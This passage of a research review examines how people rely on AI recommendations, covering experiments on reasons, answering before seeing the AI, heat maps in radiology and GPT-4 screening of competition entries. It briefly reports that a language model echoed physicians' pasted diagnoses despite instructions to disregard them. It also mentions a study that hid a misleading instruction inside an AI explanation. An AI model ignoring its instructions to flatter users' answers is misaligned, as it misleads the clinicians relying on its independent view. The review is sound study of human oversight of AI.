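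The origin of the data is a more serious problem. Srivastava and Feigh reused data from their earlier experiments for the conditions with nothing added and with context, and recruited new people only for the two conditions with a reason. They say the reused data came from both earlier phases, but also that the computer was right 60% of the time in all the data, which fits only phase 2. If the comparison group came only from phase 2, the 70% baseline comes from the 30 people in that phase who had no context.

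Randomisation makes groups comparable only if the researchers draw them from the same pool at the same time. Comparing context with nothing is therefore fair, though it repeats the phase 2 result with the same people, and so is comparing reason alone with both together. But the two most interesting comparisons, reason with nothing and reason with context, each use different batches of recruits. Batches from an online platform can differ a good deal. Phase 1, for example, happened to recruit 70 women and 20 men. A difference in experience or motivation between batches could produce part of the ten-point gain in accuracy, or hide a difference between reasons and context.

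### Persuasion or help?

More sway is not necessarily worse. Sway counts corrections and newly introduced mistakes together, and Srivastava and Feigh did not report them separately. People with context had fewer mistakes left to correct when the recommendation appeared. Invented figures for 100 trials show how this could produce the same pattern without any difference in gullibility:

| | Reason only | Context only |
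|---|---|---|
| Right before the recommendation | 74 | 80 |
| Switches that correct a mistake | 8 | 2 |
| Switches that introduce a mistake | 2 | 2 |
| Right at the end | 80 | 80 |

The computer's recommendations mislead both groups equally often, but the group with the reason switches ten times and the other group four. Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context is better at reducing over-reliance, which depends on reading the extra switches as harmful. The agreement rates give little support for that reading, since agreement with wrong recommendations fell towards 40% with either addition. They also conclude that context helped people to recognise where the computer failed, although they did not ask participants about this.

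The sentence may even have helped people tell good recommendations from bad. Participants who got only a reason with the recommendation and those who got nothing added judged the flight path from the same six charts. If their first judgements were equally accurate, the ten-point gap must have opened after the recommendation appeared, through more corrections, fewer harmful switches, or both. But the group with the reason may have learned from earlier sentences to read the charts better, or may have been more able to begin with. The accuracy of the first judgements would help to decide between these possibilities, but Srivastava and Feigh recorded the judgements without reporting their accuracy.

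The computer still influenced users even though they saw the sentence after committing to a choice and could inspect the charts it pointed to. They often followed wrong recommendations and were at least as ready to change their minds as people with context.

### Later experiments with reasons after a first judgement

Mars participants saw the recommendation and its reason at the same moment, so their final decisions combine the effects of both. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately. In its first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was a written reason from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in half of the experiment and a heat map for an image-reading network in the other half. Accuracy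 rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The sample is small, but the explanation made people more confident without making them more accurate.

Reasons did help in another of Cohen and colleagues' studies, which used logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose questions that ChatGPT-5 answered correctly 60% of the time, as in the Mars task. The 80 participants saw its answer from the start. With the answer alone, they accepted 62.5% of right answers and corrected 27.5% of wrong ones. With reasons added, they accepted 89.2% and corrected 47.5%, which raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrections, so at least one set is probably a copying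 error, but the 24-point gain is large enough that the effect is probably real.

One plausible difference is that a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question. In the Mars task, participants could check whether the acceleration looked bad, but the one-sentence reason gave no argument for why bad acceleration meant "abort".

People may also not bother to check. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) followed nearly the same order of events as the Mars task. Its 283 online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI, which was a script in the first round of the study and a deliberately weakened statistical model in the second, was right in 11 of 15 cases. Some participants saw no reason for the suggestion. The others saw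 how much each fact about the student had counted, shown as coloured highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text.

The effect of the reason varied by format, although the content was the same in all three. Compared with no reason, the odds that a participant who disagreed with the AI would switch to its recommendation were about 6.5 times as high with the text and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart, though both estimates are very uncertain. Highlighting made no clear difference. Among participants without experience of AI, the text was almost as persuasive when the AI was wrong (they switched in 73.3% of disagreements) as when it was right (76.7%). Participants with experience distinguished the two cases better, switching in 36.9% of disagreements when the AI was wrong and 51.1% when it was right.

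Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation that told readers to pick the incorrect option. Of the participants who reached this test and passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, and people generally spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them. A reason that users can check offers little protection when they have made the same mistake as the AI, which must have happened often in phase 2 of the Mars task. The analyses by Spillner and colleagues were exploratory, because the failed attention test had led them to abandon their original questions.

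The choice of which facts to cite can steer people too. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, first estimated which criteria each of 167 participants used. In the main trials, participants decided, saw a prediction with an explanation, and decided again. The predictions stayed the same, but the explanations matched the participant's own criteria to varying degrees. Agreement with the AI rose when people predicted incomes or whether someone would want a second date. When they predicted reoffending, their trust and satisfaction rose but their agreement did not. A mission computer could gain influence in the same way if it learned which two or three of the six charts a commander favours and cited those.

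### Untested variants of the sentence

Srivastava and Feigh tried one form of reason in the Mars task, leaving several obvious alternatives untested. For example, a graded reason could state how close each curve came to its limit, to distinguish marginal cases from hopeless ones. The words "risky" and "particularly bad" imply some grading, but the study did not vary them between conditions.

A reason could also cover both the dangerous acceleration and the safe heat load and velocity. When an AI's sources conflict, Mishra and colleagues similarly recommend explaining the conflict itself instead of making a separate case for each source.

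The number of cited figures may also matter. Mishra and colleagues found that showing separate verdicts from photographs and specifications made people follow the advice more, but only when the two verdicts agreed. This happened even though the study's cases were selected so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Three charts that all look bad may persuade users in the same way, particularly when heating and acceleration result from the same steep entry and so are not independent evidence. Comparing one, three and six cited charts would show whether more figures help users check the recommendation or merely impress them.

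An explanation could also describe the likely result, such as a probe that overheats, instead of the charts. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a pilot study on lending with 121 people, over-reliance was 62.0% without explanations, 62.5% with reasons based on features and 70.9% with predicted outcomes. With about 40 people in each group, the nine-point gap could be due to chance. The reasons based on features had no effect, which fits poorly with the later results of Spillner and colleagues.

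The hardest test would use errors that the charts don't show, such as a wrong mass for the probe. A sentence citing any three charts would then match what the participant saw. Longer reasons from language models are closer to this case than the Mars sentences were.

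## Doctors reading scans: answering before the AI, and heat maps

The Mars experiments could not show whether it helps people to judge before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers in medical imaging have tested this by comparing professionals who see the AI's findings immediately with others who answer first.

### Veterinary radiologists, with the AI first or second

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. All read the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray. The other eight completed all 33 answers, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's findings and could revise their answers.

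The AI averaged the predictions of eight neural networks. Its display showed a confidence figure for every finding and a red triangle beside any finding at 60% or more. Fogliato and colleagues judged correctness by the majority view of 10 to 13 expert radiologists and favoured images on which those experts had disagreed.

| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI's | 91% | 89% |
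| Flagged findings that the radiologist marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right, clearer findings only | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong, clearer findings only | 62% | 66% |

About 93% of the findings were absent, so radiologists and the AI would agree most of the time anyway. The flagged findings are more informative, and the gap for them is six points (p = 0.07, which passes Fogliato and colleagues' lenient threshold of 0.1). The last two rows cover findings on which experts seldom disagree. Each finding has only two possible answers, so a radiologist who is wrong where the AI is wrong has agreed with it. Over-reliance was therefore 38% when radiologists saw the AI's answer at once and 34% when they answered first, and under-reliance was 4% and 6%. Radiologists who answered first followed less of the AI's advice,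 both correct and incorrect, but with standard errors of two and four points, the difference in over-reliance could easily be chance.

Findings with AI confidence close to the 60% line give stronger evidence, because they differ little except that some are flagged. Radiologists who saw the AI at once marked 20% of findings as present when its confidence was just below the line and 48% when it was just above. For those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. Some rise is expected because findings with higher scores are more often real, but the larger rise among radiologists who saw the AI at once suggests that the red triangle itself influenced them. The flags had little influence on critical findings, which need immediate care. Radiologists marked 67% of flagged critical findings as present when they saw the AI at once and 65% when they answered first, compared with 76% and 65%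 of flagged findings that were less serious.

### Holding to the first answer

Answering first took no extra time. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, partly because those who had already answered often spent little time on the AI's findings. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and their sway was about 5%.

The published rates give a rough estimate of how often the radiologists were right to keep their answers when the AI disagreed. Their final accuracy was 90%, the AI's was 94%, and the two still disagreed on 11% of findings. Exactly one of them was right in each disagreement, so the AI's four-point lead means that it was right on about 7.5 of those 11 percentage points and the radiologists on 3.5. The AI was therefore right in roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreements. Judged against the panel's majority, most of the radiologists' refusals to change their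 answers were mistakes, though a single expert may have good grounds for disagreeing with the panel on a hard image.

This is anchoring on one's own first answer. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision. The radiologists who answered first also found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance.

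Their reaction to disagreement is more worrying, because disagreement should make people more cautious. When radiologists had marked a finding that the AI did not flag, those who had answered first wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. These rates varied greatly between individuals, but they provide no evidence that recording a first answer made radiologists more alert to conflict with the AI.

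The layout may have contributed, because someone who has just completed 33 answers has to search the form again for disagreements with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues propose showing only the disagreements.

Radiologists undervalue AI advice in other settings too. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent, which makes agreement between the two look like stronger confirmation than it is.

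### Interfaces that make users think first

Answering first is one of several forms of cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and proposed replacing a harmless one.

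Some participants worked without the AI. Two designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. In the three forcing designs, participants answered first and could then revise, had to click to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
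| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by 16 points, but participants still found the right ingredient far less often than people who had never seen the wrong advice. Accuracy over all meals barely changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, which implies that accuracy on those meals was about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. For the complete answer, ingredient and replacement together, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

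The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The result supports making people pause, but does not show that answering first is the best way to do it.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were not statistically significant. Participants who rated a system higher on trust and preference tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would lean towards the riskier interface.

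Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants by need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of complete correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose only from 3% to about 6%, which was not a significant increase. The two groups gained almost equally at finding the ingredient (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%). Forcing helped both groups notice the error, but mainly people high in the trait went on to work out the best replacement.

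### Trials of order since 2025

Newer studies have used language models, and it is still unclear which order is better. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with special instructions. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The three-point gap between the groups' final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On final diagnoses and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, seeing the AI's analysis first gave a clear advantage of 8.9 points.

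That trial measured overall quality. It did not plant errors in the advice, and the AI alone scored 87%, so it provides little evidence about what happens when the recommendation is wrong. It did show a hazard of answering first that older systems did not have. The physicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the model tended to repeat them, despite instructions to disregard the physician's input. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A designer who has users answer first must therefore also keep their answers away from the AI.

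Doctors who answer before seeing the AI can also agree with it more often than those who see it from the start, the opposite of the veterinary study's result. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE, a medical language model that searches the research literature, on 82 difficult hormone cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then reviewed PULSE's output and diagnosed the case again. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start. Doctor and AI ended with one right and the other wrong in 6% to 15% of cases when the doctors answered first, compared with 12% to 37% when they saw the output from the start.

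The doctors who answered first corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, whereas the veterinary radiologists hardly changed their answers. One likely reason is that PULSE's top diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for unaided junior specialists, while the veterinary AI was only a few points ahead of its users. Users may also reconsider a single difficult diagnosis more readily than a form with 33 boxes. The two groups in the PULSE study were small and differed in seniority, so the comparison is suggestive at best. None of the five who answered first did better than PULSE alone.

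In a 2026 study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested the effect of deliberately wrong AI advice shown before or after radiologists made their own reading. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI that rated each one for suspicion of cancer. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the AI's rating came first, radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When it came second, they switched from a correct first reading to the wrong rating in 61 of 180 (34%).

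Those two rates measure slightly different things, because the second counts only harmful switches and leaves out cases in which the radiologist had already made the AI's mistake. Even so, giving an answer before seeing the AI's offered little protection here. Pesapane's team calls these switches "anchoring", although the radiologists abandoned their own answers instead of sticking to them. The team suggests an unaided first reading as part of a safer workflow, but its own figures support this only weakly.

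The argument for that proposal is stronger when the task involves searching an image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study in which readers found a median of 71% of cancers without the AI, but only 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. With the misleading prompts on screen, they looked less often and for less time. A reader who never looks at a spot has no judgement of it to compare with the AI's, and an unaided first reading at least ensures that the reader searches the image.

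Experience protects radiologists from AI errors more in some studies than in others. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw category suggestions supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built up trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), false alarms reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage in the aneurysm study comes from only 30 readings.

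Hospitals may also find it hard to keep radiologists' first readings separate from the AI's recommendations. During a nationwide introduction of AI in German breast screening, the list of waiting cases showed the AI's "normal" tag, so radiologists could see part of its recommendation before opening any images. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), some radiologists read all the cases with that tag in the AI-supported software and then switched to other software for the rest.

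Answering before the AI might still be worthwhile if it taught people to judge better on their own. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) offers little support for this. In its experiment, 552 American adults practised checking health claims, some with an AI that gave its answer first and others with one that began with the evidence. The versions also differed in whether people committed to an initial answer. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI answers. Those who had started with the evidence did no better than those who had seen the AI's answer first, and may have done slightly worse (odds ratio 0.79, p = 0.052).

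### What a heat map shows

When an AI reads images, the usual explanation is a heat map (or saliency map), a coloured overlay on the scan. Grad-CAM, a common method, calculates which regions of the image did most to raise the network's score for a given diagnosis and colours them most strongly. Each map is a local explanation, meaning that it applies only to one scan and one diagnosis.

A heat map shows a location, but not what the network detected there, why that feature counts towards the diagnosis, or whether the final score is sensible. A doctor can check whether the coloured region is medically relevant. Colour over an irrelevant region suggests that the network had a bad reason for its answer, but the answer can still be wrong when the region is relevant.

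Heat maps can help a reader notice an AI's mistake or can hide it, and two studies from 2026 contain examples of each. In *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis*, a network that classified bone tumours highlighted relevant areas when it was right and missed them when it was wrong, so its maps could have alerted a reader to its errors. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, the map for one cancer overlapped the lesion, but the AI had scored the case at only 0.087 on a scale where 1 means certain cancer. A reader who looked only at the map would have assumed that the AI had found the cancer.

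### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In an experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps expose a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 were shown explanations and 231 were not. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

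Two of the nine cases came without AI and set the baseline (HealthDay, 2023), and six came with an AI prediction (AHRQ PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024). The model, an image network built for research, scored the likelihood of each disease from the chest X-ray. Clinicians in the explanation group also saw a heat map of the X-ray. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had trained to be biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

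The changes in this table come from University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* and, for the last row, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| | Change in accuracy | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | about 73% |
| Standard model, score only | +2.9 points | about 76% |
| Standard model, score and heat map | +4.4 points | about 77% |
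| Biased model, score only | −11.3 points | about 62% |
| Biased model, score and heat map | about −9 points | about 64% |

Without heat maps, the biased model did almost four times as much harm as the standard model did good. A hospital would therefore lose the whole benefit if the model were biased for about one patient in five (0.8 × 2.9 ≈ 0.2 × 11.3).

Heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, and Jabbour's team concluded that they did not help clinicians overcome the bias, even though the maps showed the fault. For the model biased by age, they highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common in old people and has nothing to do with pneumonia. To benefit from the map, a clinician had to recognise what the highlighted area was, understand that the score depended on it, and then discount the score. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation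 and what it is communicating.

Other evidence suggests that users often miss that second part. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), a study of software that identifies genetic syndromes from faces, participants did not seem to distinguish heat maps from a separate display of each facial region's relevance, and used the two names interchangeably.

The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were hospital generalists, and they received the AI's score along with the case. Radiologists might have found the heat maps easier to read. Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's score might also have helped the clinicians notice its errors, but the experiment did not include this step.

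### Heat maps in later reader studies

Later results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of its sample, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance.

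Pesapane's mammography study is the main evidence for heat maps. When radiologists saw the AI's rating first, the rate at which they followed wrong ratings fell from 36% without heat maps to 18% with them. When they read the scan first, the rate of harmful switches fell from 34% to 17%. The least experienced readers improved most, from 42% to 20% when the AI came first.

Two features of the design may have inflated that gain. The six radiologists read the same mammograms in three phases at least a month apart, and the phase with heat maps came last, so some of the improvement could reflect practice. The researchers also created the errors by altering the AI's ratings. If the maps still came from the unaltered network, a map could contradict the false rating beside it. When a network makes a real mistake, both the map and the wrong rating come from that network, so the two need not conflict.

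## Screening innovations: pass-or-fail advice with and without written reasons

A heat map marks a place on a scan and leaves the doctor to work out why it matters, whereas a language model can write out the full argument for a recommendation. An experiment at MIT Solve, an MIT programme that funds social ventures through yearly competitions, compared recommendations that came with written reasons to the same recommendations without them.

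*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an August 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes how 228 people screened 48 applications drawn at random from the 531 entries to a competition on fair access to health care. The screeners made 3,002 pass-or-fail decisions.

### The screening task

Screeners checked each application against five criteria and rejected it if it failed any one. An application had to be complete and intelligible, have at least a prototype, address the competition's question, depend on technology, and be good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. MIT Solve's staff regarded the second, third and fourth criteria as matters of fact, and the first and last as matters of judgement.

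For each criterion, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the application and two examples from the previous year, one that had passed and one that had failed. The model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a probability that the application met the criterion. An application needed at least 75% on all five criteria to pass, and 20 of the 48 did. People working without the model's advice passed 68% of applications. Lane and colleagues call the 75% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". MIT Solve wanted to remove more than half of the entries, and the model was instructed to reject anything doubtful, so a "fail" partly reflected how strictly the screening had been set up.

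The prompt printed in the paper's appendix swaps its two examples, with a rejected application under "passes" and an accepted one under "failed". This is probably a slip in the appendix. If the model received the examples in that form, its advice was worse than it needed to be.

Each screener worked in two of three conditions and reviewed 5 to 15 applications in each. In the "human-only" condition, the screener saw no recommendation. In the second, the screener saw GPT-4's pass or fail on each criterion, and in the third, the screener also saw its written reasons, which were about 200 words long. Screeners in every condition, including the human-only one, could read the full application and open an AI-written summary of it.

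Screeners did not record a judgement before seeing the advice, so the experiment measures differences between conditions, not individual changes of mind. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each application. Screeners who were given written reasons took no longer than the others, so the time they spent reading GPT-4's argument reduced the time they spent on the application.

### How far screeners followed the advice

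Screeners agreed with GPT-4's recommendation in 54% of cases when they could not see it, 73% when they saw it without reasons and 75% when they saw it with reasons. The reasons added little agreement overall, but their effect differed greatly with the type of recommendation. The rates below come from the regression tables of Lane and colleagues.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreement without AI | Agreement, recommendation only | Agreement, with reasons |
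|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 applications) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion (11) | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement (17) | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Written reasons made a clear difference only in the last row (p = 0.006), where the gap was nearly 12 points. The gap stays the same size when the analysis allows for differences between screeners and between applications. However, the 1,018 decisions cover only 17 applications, so they are far from independent.

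Expertise did little to stop screeners from following GPT-4's advice. Of the 228 screeners, the 72 experts worked for MIT Solve or had reviewed or sponsored for it, and the other 156 were students and recent graduates. When GPT-4 failed an application on a matter of judgement, its recommendation raised the experts' rejection rate by 12 points without written reasons and by 27 with them. For non-experts, the increases were 23 and 34 points. Experts did resist written reasons for passing an application, which raised their pass rate by only 3 points, compared with 16 for non-experts.

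### Why reasons for rejection had more influence

People already passed 78% of the applications that GPT-4 recommended passing, so its advice could change only the other 22% of those decisions. A recommendation without reasons closed about 47% of that gap. It closed 56% of the gap on factual failures but only 27% on failures of judgement. Adding reasons raised the last figure to 42%, close to the influence the other recommendations had without reasons. Screeners seem to have given less weight to a bare "not good enough", treating it as one opinion among many, and written reasons made up most of the difference.

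The screening rule also favours arguments against an application. An application must meet all five criteria to pass, so a persuasive paragraph about one weakness is enough to reject it. In interviews, screeners said they tended to give applicants the benefit of the doubt when they saw no clear ground for rejection. GPT-4's reasons supplied such a ground. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a company's account of the latest version of the study, adds the researchers' explanation, negativity bias: people give bad news more weight than good, and rejecting an application involves no commitment.

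Screeners can check a factual failure against the application form, but they can't look up whether an application deserves a reviewer's time. The form asked about the stage of development and the number of people served, so screeners could compare a reason such as "no prototype yet" with the applicant's answer.

Lane and colleagues looked for signs of checking in the screeners' mouse clicks. They conclude that on factual failures, people who engaged more deeply overrode GPT-4 more often, especially when they had written reasons. Their table does not support this, because more clicking went with more rejection even when screeners had reasons. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of clicks was associated with a fall in the probability of passing the application of 0.394 without AI and 0.109 with reasons (−0.394 + 0.285). People who click a lot may also differ from those who don't.

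### Whether the decisions improved

In the 2024 version of the paper, MIT Solve judges assessed quality by rating the same applications separately on four qualities. If screeners choose well, the applications they pass should have higher ratings than the ones they fail. The table gives this difference in points on the judges' scale, where average ratings ranged from about 3.3 to 4.3.

| Judges' rating | No AI | Recommendation only | With reasons |
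|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the competition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of advice helped screeners separate stronger applications from weaker ones. Lane and colleagues write that the bare recommendation outperformed the version with reasons, but the largest difference between their estimates is less than 0.07, with standard errors of about 0.05. The version with reasons did better on feasibility. The 2024 data show no benefit from adding reasons and no clear harm.

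Later versions describe the same study of 228 people and 48 applications more negatively. The 2024 title asked about an "advantage", and its abstract stressed that the effect of reasons depended on the type of criterion. By August 2025 the title was *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. The new abstract, reposted on the blog Ethical Psychology (2025), reports that AI advice made screeners 19 percentage points more likely to agree with GPT-4. It still reports that both kinds of advice led to better screening than no advice, but warns that reasons may increase the rejection of promising ideas. The conference version by Lane and colleagues (2025) gives the increase in agreement as "19% more likely", but a rise from 54% to 73% is 19 percentage points, or about 35% in relative terms.

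The 2026 version goes further. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations improved decisions when given without reasons, but not when given with them. The benchmark had also changed. According to Okoone, four experts now judged whether each decision was correct, a false acceptance (passing an application that the experts would reject) or a false rejection (failing one that they would advance). Reasons reduced false acceptances but "substantially" increased false rejections.

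Co-author Charles Ayoubi said in an interview for ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that when GPT-4 wrongly recommended rejection, screeners overrode it 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation and 40% if they also saw reasons.

A halving of that size must concern very few applications. Across all of GPT-4's rejections, right and wrong, the 2024 tables have screeners overriding 40% of bare recommendations and 35% of those with reasons. Let s be the share of rejections that were wrong. If overrides of the wrong ones fell by 40 points, and overrides of the right ones did not rise, then

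0.40 × s ≤ 0.05, so s ≤ 0.125.

An eighth of GPT-4's 28 rejections is three or four applications. If s was larger, screeners with reasons must have overridden more of the correct rejections, which is hard to reconcile with their making fewer false acceptances. The fall from 80% to 40% may be real but still depend on what GPT-4 happened to write about three ventures.

The change of benchmark also matters because an average rating treats a borderline application as borderline, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict counts it fully on one side. With 48 applications, a few such cases can decide whether an effect appears. Measured against the 2024 ratings, screeners with reasons had a clear lead over unaided screeners on three of the four qualities and a weaker lead on impact. Measured against the 2026 verdicts, they had no lead. The finding to rely on is the one common to all versions, that reasons made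 people more likely to follow the recommendation but did not make their choices better than the recommendation alone did.

Press accounts have made the result sound broader than it is. Wright calls all 228 screeners "experienced evaluators", although more than two thirds were students or recent graduates. Okoone reports that screeners accepted GPT-4's advice 67% of the time, but that figure matches the 2024 average that includes people who saw no advice. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* adds that reviewers went along with the AI's approval of poor ideas, but in the 2024 data, written reasons did not increase agreement with approvals.

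### Surprising advice without a reason

Designers should not be quick to leave reasons out, because people who receive an unexpected recommendation without a reason may invent one. In *Sensemaking and AI* (2026), di Prisco and Dello Russo ran three experiments on reactions to unexpected and unexplained AI suggestions. They wanted to know what happens when a person's "frame", the assumptions used to interpret a task, has just failed.

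After such a failure, participants were more likely to accept the AI's suggestion blindly, and also more likely to work hard at explaining it. When di Prisco and Dello Russo had people think aloud, they found that this effort often went into justifying the suggestion rather than scrutinizing it. Participants stopped working on the original problem and searched for whatever would make the AI right, ignoring other clues. The researchers call this "problematization pivoting", and their third experiment found signs that it hurts performance when the suggestion is wrong.

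This is relevant to the MIT Solve result, because a recommendation without written reasons still moved screeners by 20 points on matters of judgement. They could look in the application for a weakness that would justify GPT-4's "fail". With a written reason, screeners don't have to look for a weakness themselves and risk finding none.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) makes the opposing case. It argues that blind trust is not the only reason people follow wrong advice. They also weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

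Suppose, for example, that the AI is wrong in one case out of five and avoiding an error is worth 10 points. Checking is worth 2 points on average, so a sensible person checks only when the effort is equivalent to losing less than 2 points.

| | Effort of solving the task alone | Effort of checking the explanation | What the explanation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 1 | 1 | Nothing: the person checks anyway |
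| Hard task, clear explanation | 5 | 1 | The person now checks |
| Hard task, difficult explanation | 5 | 5 | Nothing: the person accepts the advice either way |

If avoiding an error is worth 30 points, checking is worth 6 and the person checks in every row.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They could easily vary the difficulty of the mazes, and following a marked route takes much less effort than finding one. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in hard mazes but made no clear difference in easy ones. They helped less when they were hard to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. In the last study, the value participants put on the explanations fitted the same pattern of effort and benefit.

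On this account, many earlier experiments found no effect because their explanations didn't save people any work. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives the example of a reading task in which the AI supplied a summary and an explanation of it. Checking the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, so people accepted the summary.

MIT Solve's screeners had little incentive to check the advice, because they worked under a time limit and received a flat payment of $15 to $20 or course credit. Repeating the experiment with rewards for correct decisions and no time limit would show how much of the compliance came from these working conditions and how much from the written reasons.

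### Verifiability

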